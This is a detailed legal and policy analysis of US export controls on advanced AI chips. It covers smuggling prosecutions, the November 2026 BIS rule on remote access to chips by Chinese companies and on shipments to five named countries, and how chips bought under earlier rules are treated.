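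In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Straw buyers told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company and prepared the goods for shipment under false descriptions. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

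One businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty that October, and prosecutors charged two other men. Because of the guilty pleas, the case is stronger evidence of smuggling than anything yet public about Megaspeed. But it provides little evidence about foreign data centers, because Thailand appears mainly as a false destination on paperwork and the relabelling took place inside the United States.

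### Singapore's fraud prosecution

Singapore has a second case, which has gone further than its Megaspeed inquiry. It began with an anonymous tip that servers possibly containing Nvidia chips were going to Malaysia and perhaps onward, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). In February 2025, police charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server suppliers. The following month, prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million.

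The prosecution has since grown to five people and six companies. Four of the companies, including Aperia International and an affiliated cloud services firm, face charges of false representation. The latest charges, on 13 November 2026, concern two firms that bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The purchases were worth more than $100 million and took place from May 2024 to February 2025, according to Boult (2026, *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*). They may overlap with the $390 million, so adding the two figures could double-count some purchases.

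The alleged crime in these cases is lying to a supplier, not breaking US export rules. Prosecutors treat the servers obtained that way as proceeds of crime, so a later buyer who had reasonable grounds to suspect the fraud can face a money laundering charge, with up to ten years in prison, even if they did not deceive the supplier. Anyone in Singapore who buys cheap secondhand servers with a vague history takes this risk.

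The authorities have not said publicly where the servers ended up. A conviction would show that someone lied to get them. That would be good reason to suspect diversion, but it would not prove that the servers reached China.

### How many chips in total?

The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had no shipment records and relied on press reports and other public evidence.

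The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months. Its reporters based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. Nvidia replied that building data centers from smuggled chips made neither technical nor economic sense, because it supports only authorized products. The lack of support is a reason to expect smuggled chips to be less useful, but buyers who cannot get the chips any other way may still want them.

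The prosecutions allow a rough check on these numbers. Megaspeed reportedly paid about $34,000 per GPU. At that price, $510 million worth of servers would contain about 15,000 GPUs, and the full $2.5 billion worth about 74,000. The Texas shipments would add fewer than 5,000. If prosecutors prove their allegations, a few networks moved enough chips over 2024 and 2025 to make the bottom of the think tank's range look too low. But the cases cannot confirm the middle estimate, since nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught. Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs are close to that estimate only by coincidence, because the company bought them over several years and an unknown number never left Malaysia.

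Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are weak evidence of diversion, although American lawmakers have singled the country out. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country. Multinational companies often pay through one office and take delivery at another, so the gap between billing and deliveries does not mean that chips went to China.

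### Working data centers or shell buyers?

Of the four cases, only Megaspeed's clearly involves working data centers. Its affiliate has servers in data centers in Malaysia, even if some of the company's other orders went to China. The Texas network needed only straw buyers and warehouses. In the server maker case, prosecutors describe front companies and fake machines, and the Southeast Asian buyer's role was apparently to pass the servers on. The Singapore prosecution is harder to classify. One of the companies charged is a cloud services firm, but the charges concern what buyers told suppliers, not whether any of them ran the servers they bought.

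Diverting chips from a working data center is harder than diverting them through a shell company, because paying customers notice when servers disappear. But a cloud company can rent out some servers and send others on before installing them. Its landlord might not know about the diverted servers, since they don't have to enter the building.

All of the third-country evidence in these cases involves Asia. None of the cases includes an allegation that chips went to China through the Gulf or Latin America.

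## What does the November 2026 rule require?

The November 2026 rule adds two license requirements for sellers of advanced chips. The first, aimed mainly at rental, covers shipments to any data center abroad that gives a large amount of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The second, aimed mainly at diversion, covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule also changes BIS's requirements for chip factories.

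### Computing power for Chinese companies

BIS put the rental control in a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It applies to anyone who exports, reexports or transfers chips in-country with knowledge that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that meet the headquarters test. The data center can be in Johor, Paris or Santiago. The control does not seem to cover data centers in the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer. A Chinese company could therefore rent from a data center in the United States without anyone needing a license under this section.

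According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers the stronger and weaker classes of advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also covers products that reach the same performance but that BIS classifies under another heading, such as encryption. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, a component that BIS lists alongside the chips.

The customer's access can be direct or indirect. A Chinese company that rents servers in its own name has direct access, and one that rents through a Singaporean reseller would presumably have indirect access. BIS also includes computing power provided "for" such a company, which could cover a contractor in Kuala Lumpur who trains a model on the company's behalf.

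BIS expects data centers and exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. This check is broader than the headquarters test. A Chinese investor's 20 percent stake in a Thai software company would not normally make the company Chinese under that test, but BIS would still expect an operator to find out about the stake.

BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies that meet the headquarters test already needed a license to buy the chips. But it treats renting less strictly than buying. It will review applications to rent them under § 744.24 case by case, whereas since 2023 it has generally presumed it will deny such companies' applications to buy advanced chips.

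The control may also affect an operator's other customers. BIS describes the controlled chips as those destined for data centers that will supply Chinese companies, rather than those the companies will use themselves. Suppose an operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company and orders 200 more for a local bank, to be installed in the same data center. Read literally, the rule requires a license for the bank's chips too. This may be one reason Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest.

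### How much is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 2,250 × 16, or 36,000, and the threshold works out like this:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3 B200s

A customer crosses the threshold at 334 of these processors. The table gives the equivalent number for other Nvidia processors, based on the company's published speeds.

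| Processor | TPP each | Most that fit within 12 million TPP | In complete servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 758 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 | About 40,000 | 300 | Four 72-processor racks |

The threshold is small for a modern AI data center. Ninety-five H100 servers, just enough to cross it, draw about 1 megawatt at full load, while new sites often have tens or hundreds of megawatts. But 95 servers are enough for serious work. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100's computing speed, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster.

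TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one day (24,000 chip-hours) is over the threshold, while one that rents 500 for a year (4.4 million chip-hours) is under it. On its face, the threshold is better suited to stopping large, fast training runs than to limiting the total computing that Chinese companies can rent.

### Each customer, or all of them together?

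BIS's explanation of the rule does not settle whether an operator should count computing power for each Chinese customer separately or for all of them together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" that meets the headquarters test and in another to computing power for "companies". The law firms' summaries also differ, with Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* using "an entity" and Morrison Foerster's using "companies".

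The difference could determine whether a mid-sized cloud company needs a license. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 200 H100s from one data center, each has about 3.2 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have about 32 million.

The rule's purpose gives some support to counting customers separately. BIS wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models, and ten small customers that do not work together cannot combine their chips for one training run. But a large customer would then have a reason to split its order among companies that look unrelated, and an operator might not find the connection. Counting all such customers together is safer until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to add up computing power as key issues for companies to raise in public comments.

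Operators may also have to add up the computing power of their sites. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, an operator might give a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a license before the transfer. Most cloud companies connect their sites in some way, and it is hard to tell from this description how much sharing makes two sites count as one.

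### Recommender systems and foreign-made equipment

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems" from the rental control because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The exemption could matter a great deal commercially, because some of China's largest technology companies run such systems for customers around the world.

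The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, and a customer can switch the same H100 from running a recommender system to training a language model. An operator relying on the exemption would therefore need good grounds to believe the customer will keep to the exempt use. The exemption does not help a Chinese company that wants to buy the chips, or a seller who needs a license because the data center is in one of the five named countries.

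The 25 percent limit for foreign-made equipment no longer protects a reseller if there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain, according to Morrison Foerster. For example, a $10 million computing system built abroad might contain $2 million of controlled US-origin parts. At 20 percent, it would normally fall outside the EAR. Under the new rule, the parts remain covered even inside the system.

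### The five named countries

The second requirement applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and to transfers within those countries. A supplier now needs a license to sell H100s to a Malaysian bank for the bank's own fraud detection, even if the bank has no Chinese owners or customers. If the bank later sells the servers to another Malaysian company, that sale needs a license too.

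American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the seller files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The first reporting cycle began on 1 December 2026, according to an investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The reports should give BIS a regular record of chips going to American data centers in the five countries, but they do not show who later rents the chips.

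The exemption does not extend to companies from other US allies. Unless another license exception applies, a Japanese cloud company building in Singapore needs a license for chips that Microsoft could receive next door without one. Gayed, who favors the rule, presents this advantage for American companies as one of its merits.

The exemption is less clear for chips that a local operator owns and rents to an American company. BIS exempts chips "destined to" American companies, and Morrison Foerster refers to American "ultimate consignees or end users". A Malaysian owner would have to show that its American tenant counts as the end user before its supplier could rely on the exemption.

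The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS describes the five countries' risk of diversion as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. Neither phrase is a measurable standard that an operator in Chile or the Philippines could use to judge whether its country might be added.

BIS also says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It promises only to "consider" responding with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status for the country in the export-control system. Import restrictions would be unusually broad for a chip rule, because they could hurt exporters with no connection to data centers. BIS does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion, and a government might lack the means to prevent it. Malaysia's trade minister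 has said that the authorities are struggling to enforce the new rules because they lack proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

The examples below show how the two requirements work together. In each one, neither the seller nor the operator is a Chinese company or on a BIS list, and no other exception applies.

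| New shipment of H100s | License needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To a Malaysian operator with only local customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| To an American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, if the seller reports | Exemption for American companies |
| To the same company, which will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | The customer's access is above 12 million TPP |
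| To a Chilean operator whose only Chinese customer will rent 500 H100s | No | The customer's access is about 7.9 million TPP |
| To a Chilean operator that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | The rental control applies in every foreign country |
| To a Chilean operator that will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No | Exemption for commercial recommender systems |

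### When the rule took effect

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. A seller with a new order for Jakarta needed a license immediately, though some goods already on their way had a short grace period. A separate 90-day period applies to data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Some news reports suggested that the 90 days applied more broadly. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) said the rule would take effect in 90 days, and Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) said companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain licenses.

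BIS issued the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies had three days after seeing the text before they had to follow it. The short notice made stockpiling difficult, but it also kept operators from pointing out unclear wording before the rule took effect. They can send comments until 19 January 2027, and the rule applies in the meantime.

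### Who wrote it, and why in November?

In Congress, supporters of tighter controls were promoting the Remote Access Security Act before the autumn's news about Nvidia. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access directly, as it now regulates exports and reexports. The House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026, but the Senate has not. On 4 December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the bill as upcoming legislation. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

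The November rule covers shipments and transfers of hardware, which existing law already lets BIS control, so it applies to an operator's new Chinese tenant only if taking on that tenant counts as a transfer. The act would let BIS require a license for the tenant's access to the hardware without having to prove a transfer.

The administration had also been drafting its own version. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it, citing two people familiar with the process. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after acknowledging a relationship with Megaspeed's Alice Huang, though he was back in the job by early December. BIS released the rule four days after he resigned, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it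 the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have determined when the rule came out, but BIS had probably started writing it before the resignation, since it runs to 132 pages and the restrictions were already "long-awaited".

BIS says in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, wrote and directed the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

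This concern is fair, because BIS now has to answer questions about the text and decide license applications under it. Experienced drafters might have caught the uncertainty over "an entity" and "companies". But BIS's own drafting has caused trouble too. It wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, and in 2026 it had to issue guidance on whether Chinese subsidiaries still needed licenses under that rule.

### Were these the right countries?

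BIS has published little evidence for its choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule contains no country-by-country account of diversion and questions whether new licenses will help more than better enforcement of the old rules would have.

The public evidence is stronger for some of the named countries than for others. Singapore and Malaysia feature in several investigations, and smugglers in the Texas case allegedly used Thailand as a false destination. Those cases give no comparable reason to name Indonesia or Brazil. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, or evidence prosecutors want to keep for a trial. It may also have named countries where it expects smugglers to move next, but that would be different from saying their risk is already high.

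Even in Malaysia's case, American supporters of strict controls have proposed other remedies. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with starting to crack down. He recommended helping them check who really owns new data center companies and adding software to chips to make diversion harder. He also suggested faster customs clearance for shipments with such protections. Licensing can work alongside these measures, and it gives BIS a chance to stop a doubtful sale before the chips leave. But license officers still need reliable information about the buyer, which Cotton's proposals were meant to provide.

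The affected governments have reacted cautiously so far. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Malaysia asked Washington for clarification, and its minister said the government would notify 117 approved data center projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

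### Can BIS handle the applications?

The rule adds to BIS's work by requiring it to decide applications for ordinary buyers in five more countries, assess data centers with Chinese customers one by one, and process the monthly reports. The EAR allow 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, but that period can pause while BIS waits for information. A delay of a few months can be expensive for an operator that has already paid for a building and a power supply.

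The new system is modest compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, and its exemption for American companies means that BIS doesn't have to review applications from some of the biggest buyers. But BIS still has more work than it did in October 2026. The quality of its decisions will matter as much as their speed, because BIS could clear a backlog quickly by approving applications it has barely examined.

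### Will Chinese companies turn to Chinese chips?

Another objection is that Chinese AI developers who cannot rent American chips will buy more Chinese ones, which would help Huawei and other rivals of Nvidia. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of its research. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China while continuing to run finished models abroad.

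Not all of the $12.58 billion should be attributed to the rule. Delayed contracts may still go ahead once operators have licenses. Nvidia had also begun pressing its customers before BIS acted. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Some operators would probably have dropped Chinese business even without a new license requirement.

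Defenders of the rule can accept the objection that it will increase demand for Chinese chips and still think it worthwhile. If Chinese factories cannot make enough good processors, developers who lose access to American ones will train fewer or weaker models, at least for some years. Chinese companies also have reasons to buy domestic chips whatever BIS does now, because it could tighten the rules again at any time. The objection becomes stronger as Chinese chips improve. It is also stronger for customers near the 12 million TPP threshold, who need only a few hundred good processors and could replace them more easily than a developer that needs 100,000.

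## How are chips bought under earlier rules treated now?

The owner of a chip that reached a data center lawfully can normally keep running it for the same customers without a license, even if BIS later changes the rules. If the owner moves the chip, sells it or puts it to a different use, the current rules apply. In November 2026, however, BIS told some operators to get a license even to continue an existing rental. It is doubtful that BIS can require this, but most operators would find it risky to refuse.

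### What the date of shipment protects

BIS judges an export by the rules in force when it took place. When it extended its license requirement to the Gulf in 2023, for example, it did not order operators there to apply for licenses for processors they were already running. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. The Export Control Reform Act, on which BIS relied for the November 2026 rule, does not expressly give BIS that power.

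This protects the original shipment, but not what the owner does with the chip afterwards. An operator that imported H100s into Johor in 2024 could in practice have moved them to Indonesia in October 2026 without asking BIS. The same move in December needs a license, because it is a reexport to one of the five named countries.

Chips that arrived under a license also remain subject to its terms, even if BIS now offers new buyers easier ones. A license covers the users and uses the applicant described to BIS, so a company in Abu Dhabi cannot rely on its own license to transfer the chips to another company.

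### Chips that someone exported unlawfully

An operator whose chips arrived in breach of the rules then in force has no such protection. General Prohibition Ten covers anyone who deals in the chips knowing of the violation, even if they had no part in it, and no license exception applies.

Buyers who don't know of a violation do not breach General Prohibition Ten, but they can lose that protection by learning of the violation later. Suppose a Thai operator bought 50 servers in 2024 from a distributor that was hiding a Chinese parent, and in 2026 the operator reads about the parent in a court filing. The filing is an allegation, not proof, but knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so it would be unwise to wait for a verdict. After reading the filing, the operator may violate the prohibition by running the servers, or even by storing them switched off.

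The seller may not have known about the parent either. Under the strict liability that Hogan Lovells describes, chips can be tied to a violation even if nobody in the supply chain meant to break the law.

BIS has applied General Prohibition Ten to AI chips in use. On 13 May 2025, it warned that companies anywhere in the world risked violating the prohibition by using certain Huawei Ascend processors, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of the foreign direct product rule.

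A year later, BIS (2026) issued guidance that was more lenient towards data centers with Nvidia chips. BIS assured "bona fide operators" that they could keep using and servicing their chips, but this assurance did not extend to buying, selling, transferring or financing them, which General Prohibition Ten also covers. An operator with chips of doubtful legal status could therefore keep running them but could not safely sell them to another data center, and a bank that knew about the problem could not safely lend against them.

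Holland & Knight notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operator." BIS did limit the assurance to operators whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR, so a company that knew about a hidden Chinese parent when it bought the chips would be unlikely to qualify.

### Was it lawful to rent chips to Chinese companies?

An operator that imported its chips lawfully may still worry about having rented them to a Chinese company. Its best defense is BIS's reply to a company that asked in October 2008 whether the EAR covered providers that let customers store data or run programs on the provider's computers. BIS (2009) said that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. Morgan Lewis (2014) explains that this is because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Sending controlled software for the customer to install would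 still be an export.

BIS (2014) restated this position when a company asked about an online store whose customers used software on the seller's servers without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who followed BIS's opinions, thought this opinion completed the guidance on how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without a license.

The opinions do not settle every question about AI data centers. Nixon Peabody (2011), another law firm, observed that the early ones covered a limited range of situations. BIS was considering what passes from the provider to the customer, not whether chips in the provider's own building undergo an in-country transfer when the customers change. That question was unlikely to come up before 2016, when BIS adopted the definition of a transfer that includes a change in end use.

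BIS applied that definition to AI training in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the same day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement concerned chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS warned that a supplier might need a license to send chips to a foreign data center for such training, and that the data center might need one to start using chips it already had for that purpose. Americans who helped with the training might also need a license.

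BIS based the warning on existing controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a license was required only if the company also knew that the model was for such a use or user. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese online retailer, with no sign of a military connection, did not violate those controls.

But the policy statement set no minimum amount of computing power, so it is still relevant to small rentals. An operator that rents 100 H100s to a company it knows is training a model for Chinese military intelligence cannot defend itself by pointing out that the rental is below the November 2026 threshold.

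### BIS's view of past deployments

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-center deployments that gave remote access to companies meeting the headquarters test. If those deployments were unlawful, General Prohibition Ten could now apply to chips that operators had thought were safe.

The best argument for BIS starts from the headquarters test. In its explanation of the rule, BIS describes the older requirement as covering chips "for entities headquartered in" the arms-embargoed countries or with an ultimate parent there. If an operator bought 1,000 processors because a Chinese company asked for exactly those, paid in advance and was going to be their only user, it would be natural to say the chips were for the Chinese company, whatever name was on the invoice. On that reading, sellers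 have needed a license for such sales since November 2023.

That argument is hard to extend to ordinary rentals, because BIS did not treat them as covered at the time. In the October 2023 rule that introduced the headquarters test, BIS asked the public how to handle Chinese companies' use of rented computing power. It would have had little reason to ask if the test already covered that use. Even in its November 2026 press release, BIS contrasted remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the technology. Wiley Rein also concludes that the earlier controls did not bar such rentals.

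American courts are also reluctant to uphold penalties for conduct that an agency had not clearly prohibited. An operator could show a judge two opinions saying that rental was outside the EAR and point out that many years passed without BIS withdrawing them.

The operator has a strong case if the deal is an ordinary cloud rental, where the customer uses capacity from a shared pool for a few months. Its case is weaker if the tenant chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and could keep it when the contract ended, since that is close to a purchase. An operator that told its supplier the chips were for local customers, while planning to rent them all to a Chinese company, may have violated the EAR by making a false statement, even if the rental itself needed no license.

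### The 90-day provision

The November 2026 rule also covers existing rentals. Data centers whose Chinese customers were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until about 17 February 2027.

Operators must have the license by then, and a pending application is not enough. BIS can take that long or longer to decide, so an operator that applied on the first day could still lack a license when the period ends. It would then have to either suspend its tenant or continue without a license.

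An operator that was still below the threshold gets no such period. If a Chinese tenant had 700 H100s on 18 November and wants another 100 in December, the operator needs a license before it provides them.

It is less clear whether the provision binds an operator that has no plans to buy more chips. Congress gave BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as well as some activities of Americans abroad. A Malaysian operator that keeps running the same chips for the same tenant is doing none of these things, so it is hard to say what the license would authorize. The penalty BIS describes also suggests that it is relying on its control over future supplies. BIS says an operator without a license will "face future export restrictions", but does not say the operator will be violating the EAR. Such restrictions mainly matter to a company that needs more American technology.

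BIS could reply that "must obtain a license" is an order, and that the use of the chips is now restricted. But the end use and the end user are the same as they were before the law changed.

The answer also matters to the operator's suppliers and lenders. If continuing the rental after 17 February is a violation, General Prohibition Ten would bar repair firms and banks that know about the rental from servicing or refinancing the chips. Otherwise, they can do so unless BIS takes action against the operator.

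The provision probably does not make it unlawful to continue an unchanged rental, but few operators could risk testing this. BIS could put the operator on the Entity List without proving a violation, which would make even network equipment and spare parts hard to get. An operator might take that risk if it plans to run its chips until they wear out and then close, but probably not if it hopes to install the next generation of processors.

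Operators are also unlikely to get a quick ruling from an American court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the usual law on challenging agency rules, so an operator would probably have to object in a penalty case or argue that BIS had exceeded its powers.

### Chips in transit on 19 November

A separate savings clause lets sellers complete some deliveries under the old rules if the shipments were already on their way when the new rule took effect. Morrison Foerster describes it as a conditional 30-day clause for "qualifying en-route shipments". The 30 days end around 19 December 2026. The clause does not give data centers extra time to keep serving tenants.

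BIS used a similar clause when it extended its chip controls to Macau. That clause covered goods on the dock for loading or already aboard a carrier, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded*. Payment alone would not have qualified servers still in a Taiwanese warehouse. Buyers with unshipped orders on 19 November should assume they need a license under the new rule too.

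### A worked example

Suppose a Malaysian operator with no Chinese parent lawfully bought 2,000 H100s without a license in 2024. Local companies use half of them. Since 2025, a Chinese-headquartered developer has used the other 1,000 to train language models, and the operator knows of no military connection. Those 1,000 chips total about 15.8 million TPP, which puts the developer above the threshold, and the exemption for recommender systems does not cover training language models. The table shows what the operator can do without a US license.

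| What the operator does | License needed? | How clear is the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | BIS says yes, by about 17 February 2027 | Doubtful that BIS can require it |
| Cuts the tenant to 758 H100s | Probably not | Fairly clear |
| Adds chips | Yes | Clear |
| Replaces failed chips with spares already at the site | Probably not | Fairly clear |
| Replaces failed chips with imported ones | Yes, unless an exception applies | Unclear while the tenant remains |
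| Sells the chips to another Malaysian company | Yes | Clear |
| Sells shares in the operating company to a Malaysian buyer | Probably not | Fairly clear |
| Sells shares in the operating company to a Chinese group | Possibly | Unclear |
| Drops the tenant | Almost certainly not | Clear in practice |

If the operator leaves its chips where they are, with the same owner and the same use, the new requirement for Malaysia does not affect them. The operator's only problem is the 90-day provision, which it could avoid by taking back 242 of the developer's 1,000 processors before the deadline. The remaining 758 would be just below the threshold, provided that BIS does not have to add in any other Chinese customers or linked sites. If the operator keeps the developer at 1,000, it should at least apply for a license, because BIS has promised to review such applications case by case.

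Every H100 the operator adds now needs a license, even if it is for the local customers. BIS can ask about the Chinese developer when it reviews the application, and an operator that ignored the February deadline could expect a refusal. Buying used chips from another company in Malaysia would not avoid the requirement.

**Replacing failed units.** An operator with 2,000 H100s cannot avoid repairs for long. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and problems with the processors or their memory caused more than half of them. At the same rate, 2,000 H100s would have about 200 processor or memory faults a year, although a restart fixes many of them.

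The operator can probably use spares already in Malaysia, since the owner and the use stay the same. It would need a license or a license exception for an imported processor. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) points out that a few exceptions can still apply to advanced chips. The most useful one here allows a supplier to replace broken parts one for one, but not to upgrade the equipment or build up a stock of spares. BIS has restricted its use for companies that meet the headquarters test, but this operator does not meet that test.

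The exception may therefore exempt a new processor from the Malaysian requirement. But the data center also supplies a large Chinese customer, and license exceptions do not normally override controls on use unless BIS says so. Until BIS clarifies this, the supplier would be safer with a license, even for a processor going into a server that only local customers use.

The operator can sell the building without a US license if it keeps the chips. Selling the chips to another Malaysian company is an in-country transfer, which requires a license. An American buyer would be exempt from the Malaysian requirement if the operator filed the reports, but the sale would still need a license under the rental control if the Chinese developer kept renting its 1,000 processors.

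The operator might find it easier to sell the chips abroad than locally. A sale to a neighboring data center needs a US license, but a sale to an ordinary company in Chile does not, provided the operator does not know of a restricted use. Malaysia would still require its own export permit for the Chilean sale.

If a buyer acquires shares in the operating company instead, the chips keep the same owner and use, so there is probably no transfer. This is less certain if the buyer is a Chinese group, because the operator would then meet the headquarters test itself, and BIS could argue that all 2,000 chips had a new end user. The group also could not expect a license for more chips. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.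 BIS might therefore let the group install a chip in Shenzhen but would refuse the same chip in Johor.

**Dropping the tenant.** The operator does not need permission to stop serving a customer, although it may owe the developer compensation under their contract. A very literal reading of the rule might require a license to give the 1,000 processors to local customers instead, because that is also a change in end use within Malaysia. BIS is unlikely to insist on this, since that would penalize an operator for doing what the rule encourages. The operator would need a license to take on another Chinese customer of the same size later.

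### Time limits and voluntary disclosure

The US government generally has five years from a violation of the EAR to seek a civil penalty or bring criminal charges. In 2024 Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of US sanctions, but did not change it for export controls. In criminal cases, a court can suspend the five-year period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country.

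The five-year limit may not protect an operator that still has the chips. If an operator learns in 2027 that a supplier exported its chips unlawfully in 2023, each time it knowingly uses them after that can be a new violation. If it runs the chips until 2030, it could face a penalty as late as 2035. There is no time limit on adding a company to the Entity List or refusing it a license.

A company that discovers a violation can report it to BIS through a voluntary self-disclosure. Under guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, this normally halves the starting point for a civil penalty, as long as BIS receives the report before the government learns of the violation some other way. The maximum civil penalty is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlicensed sale of 1,000 H100s at $34,000 each could bring a penalty of up to $68 million. BIS treats a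 deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty.

An operator that discloses a violation can no longer deny knowing about it, which is a drawback if it wants to keep its chips running. The EAR therefore allow it to ask BIS for permission to keep using, servicing or selling them. Others can also ask, such as a lender that finds a problem with its collateral. BIS permission would not prevent criminal charges, and the Justice Department has a separate disclosure program for willful violations.

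The Malaysian operator in the example has no obvious violation to disclose. If it reported its past rental as one, it would give up an argument it could well win. It could instead apply for a license to keep its tenant and state in the application that it does not accept that it needed a license before November 2026.

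## How exposed are data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia?

Until November 2026, an ordinary company in these four countries could in practice buy advanced chips without a US license and rent them to Chinese companies. Many operators built their business on this. The chips they already run are fairly safe if nothing changes. Most of the exposure is in data centers that developers have planned but not yet filled, and in the Chinese tenants they expected. Malaysia has the most at stake because it has very many unfinished projects and seems to depend heavily on Chinese customers.

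### How much capacity serves Chinese companies?

Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity. People in the industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Nobody can check this estimate against official records, because Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users.

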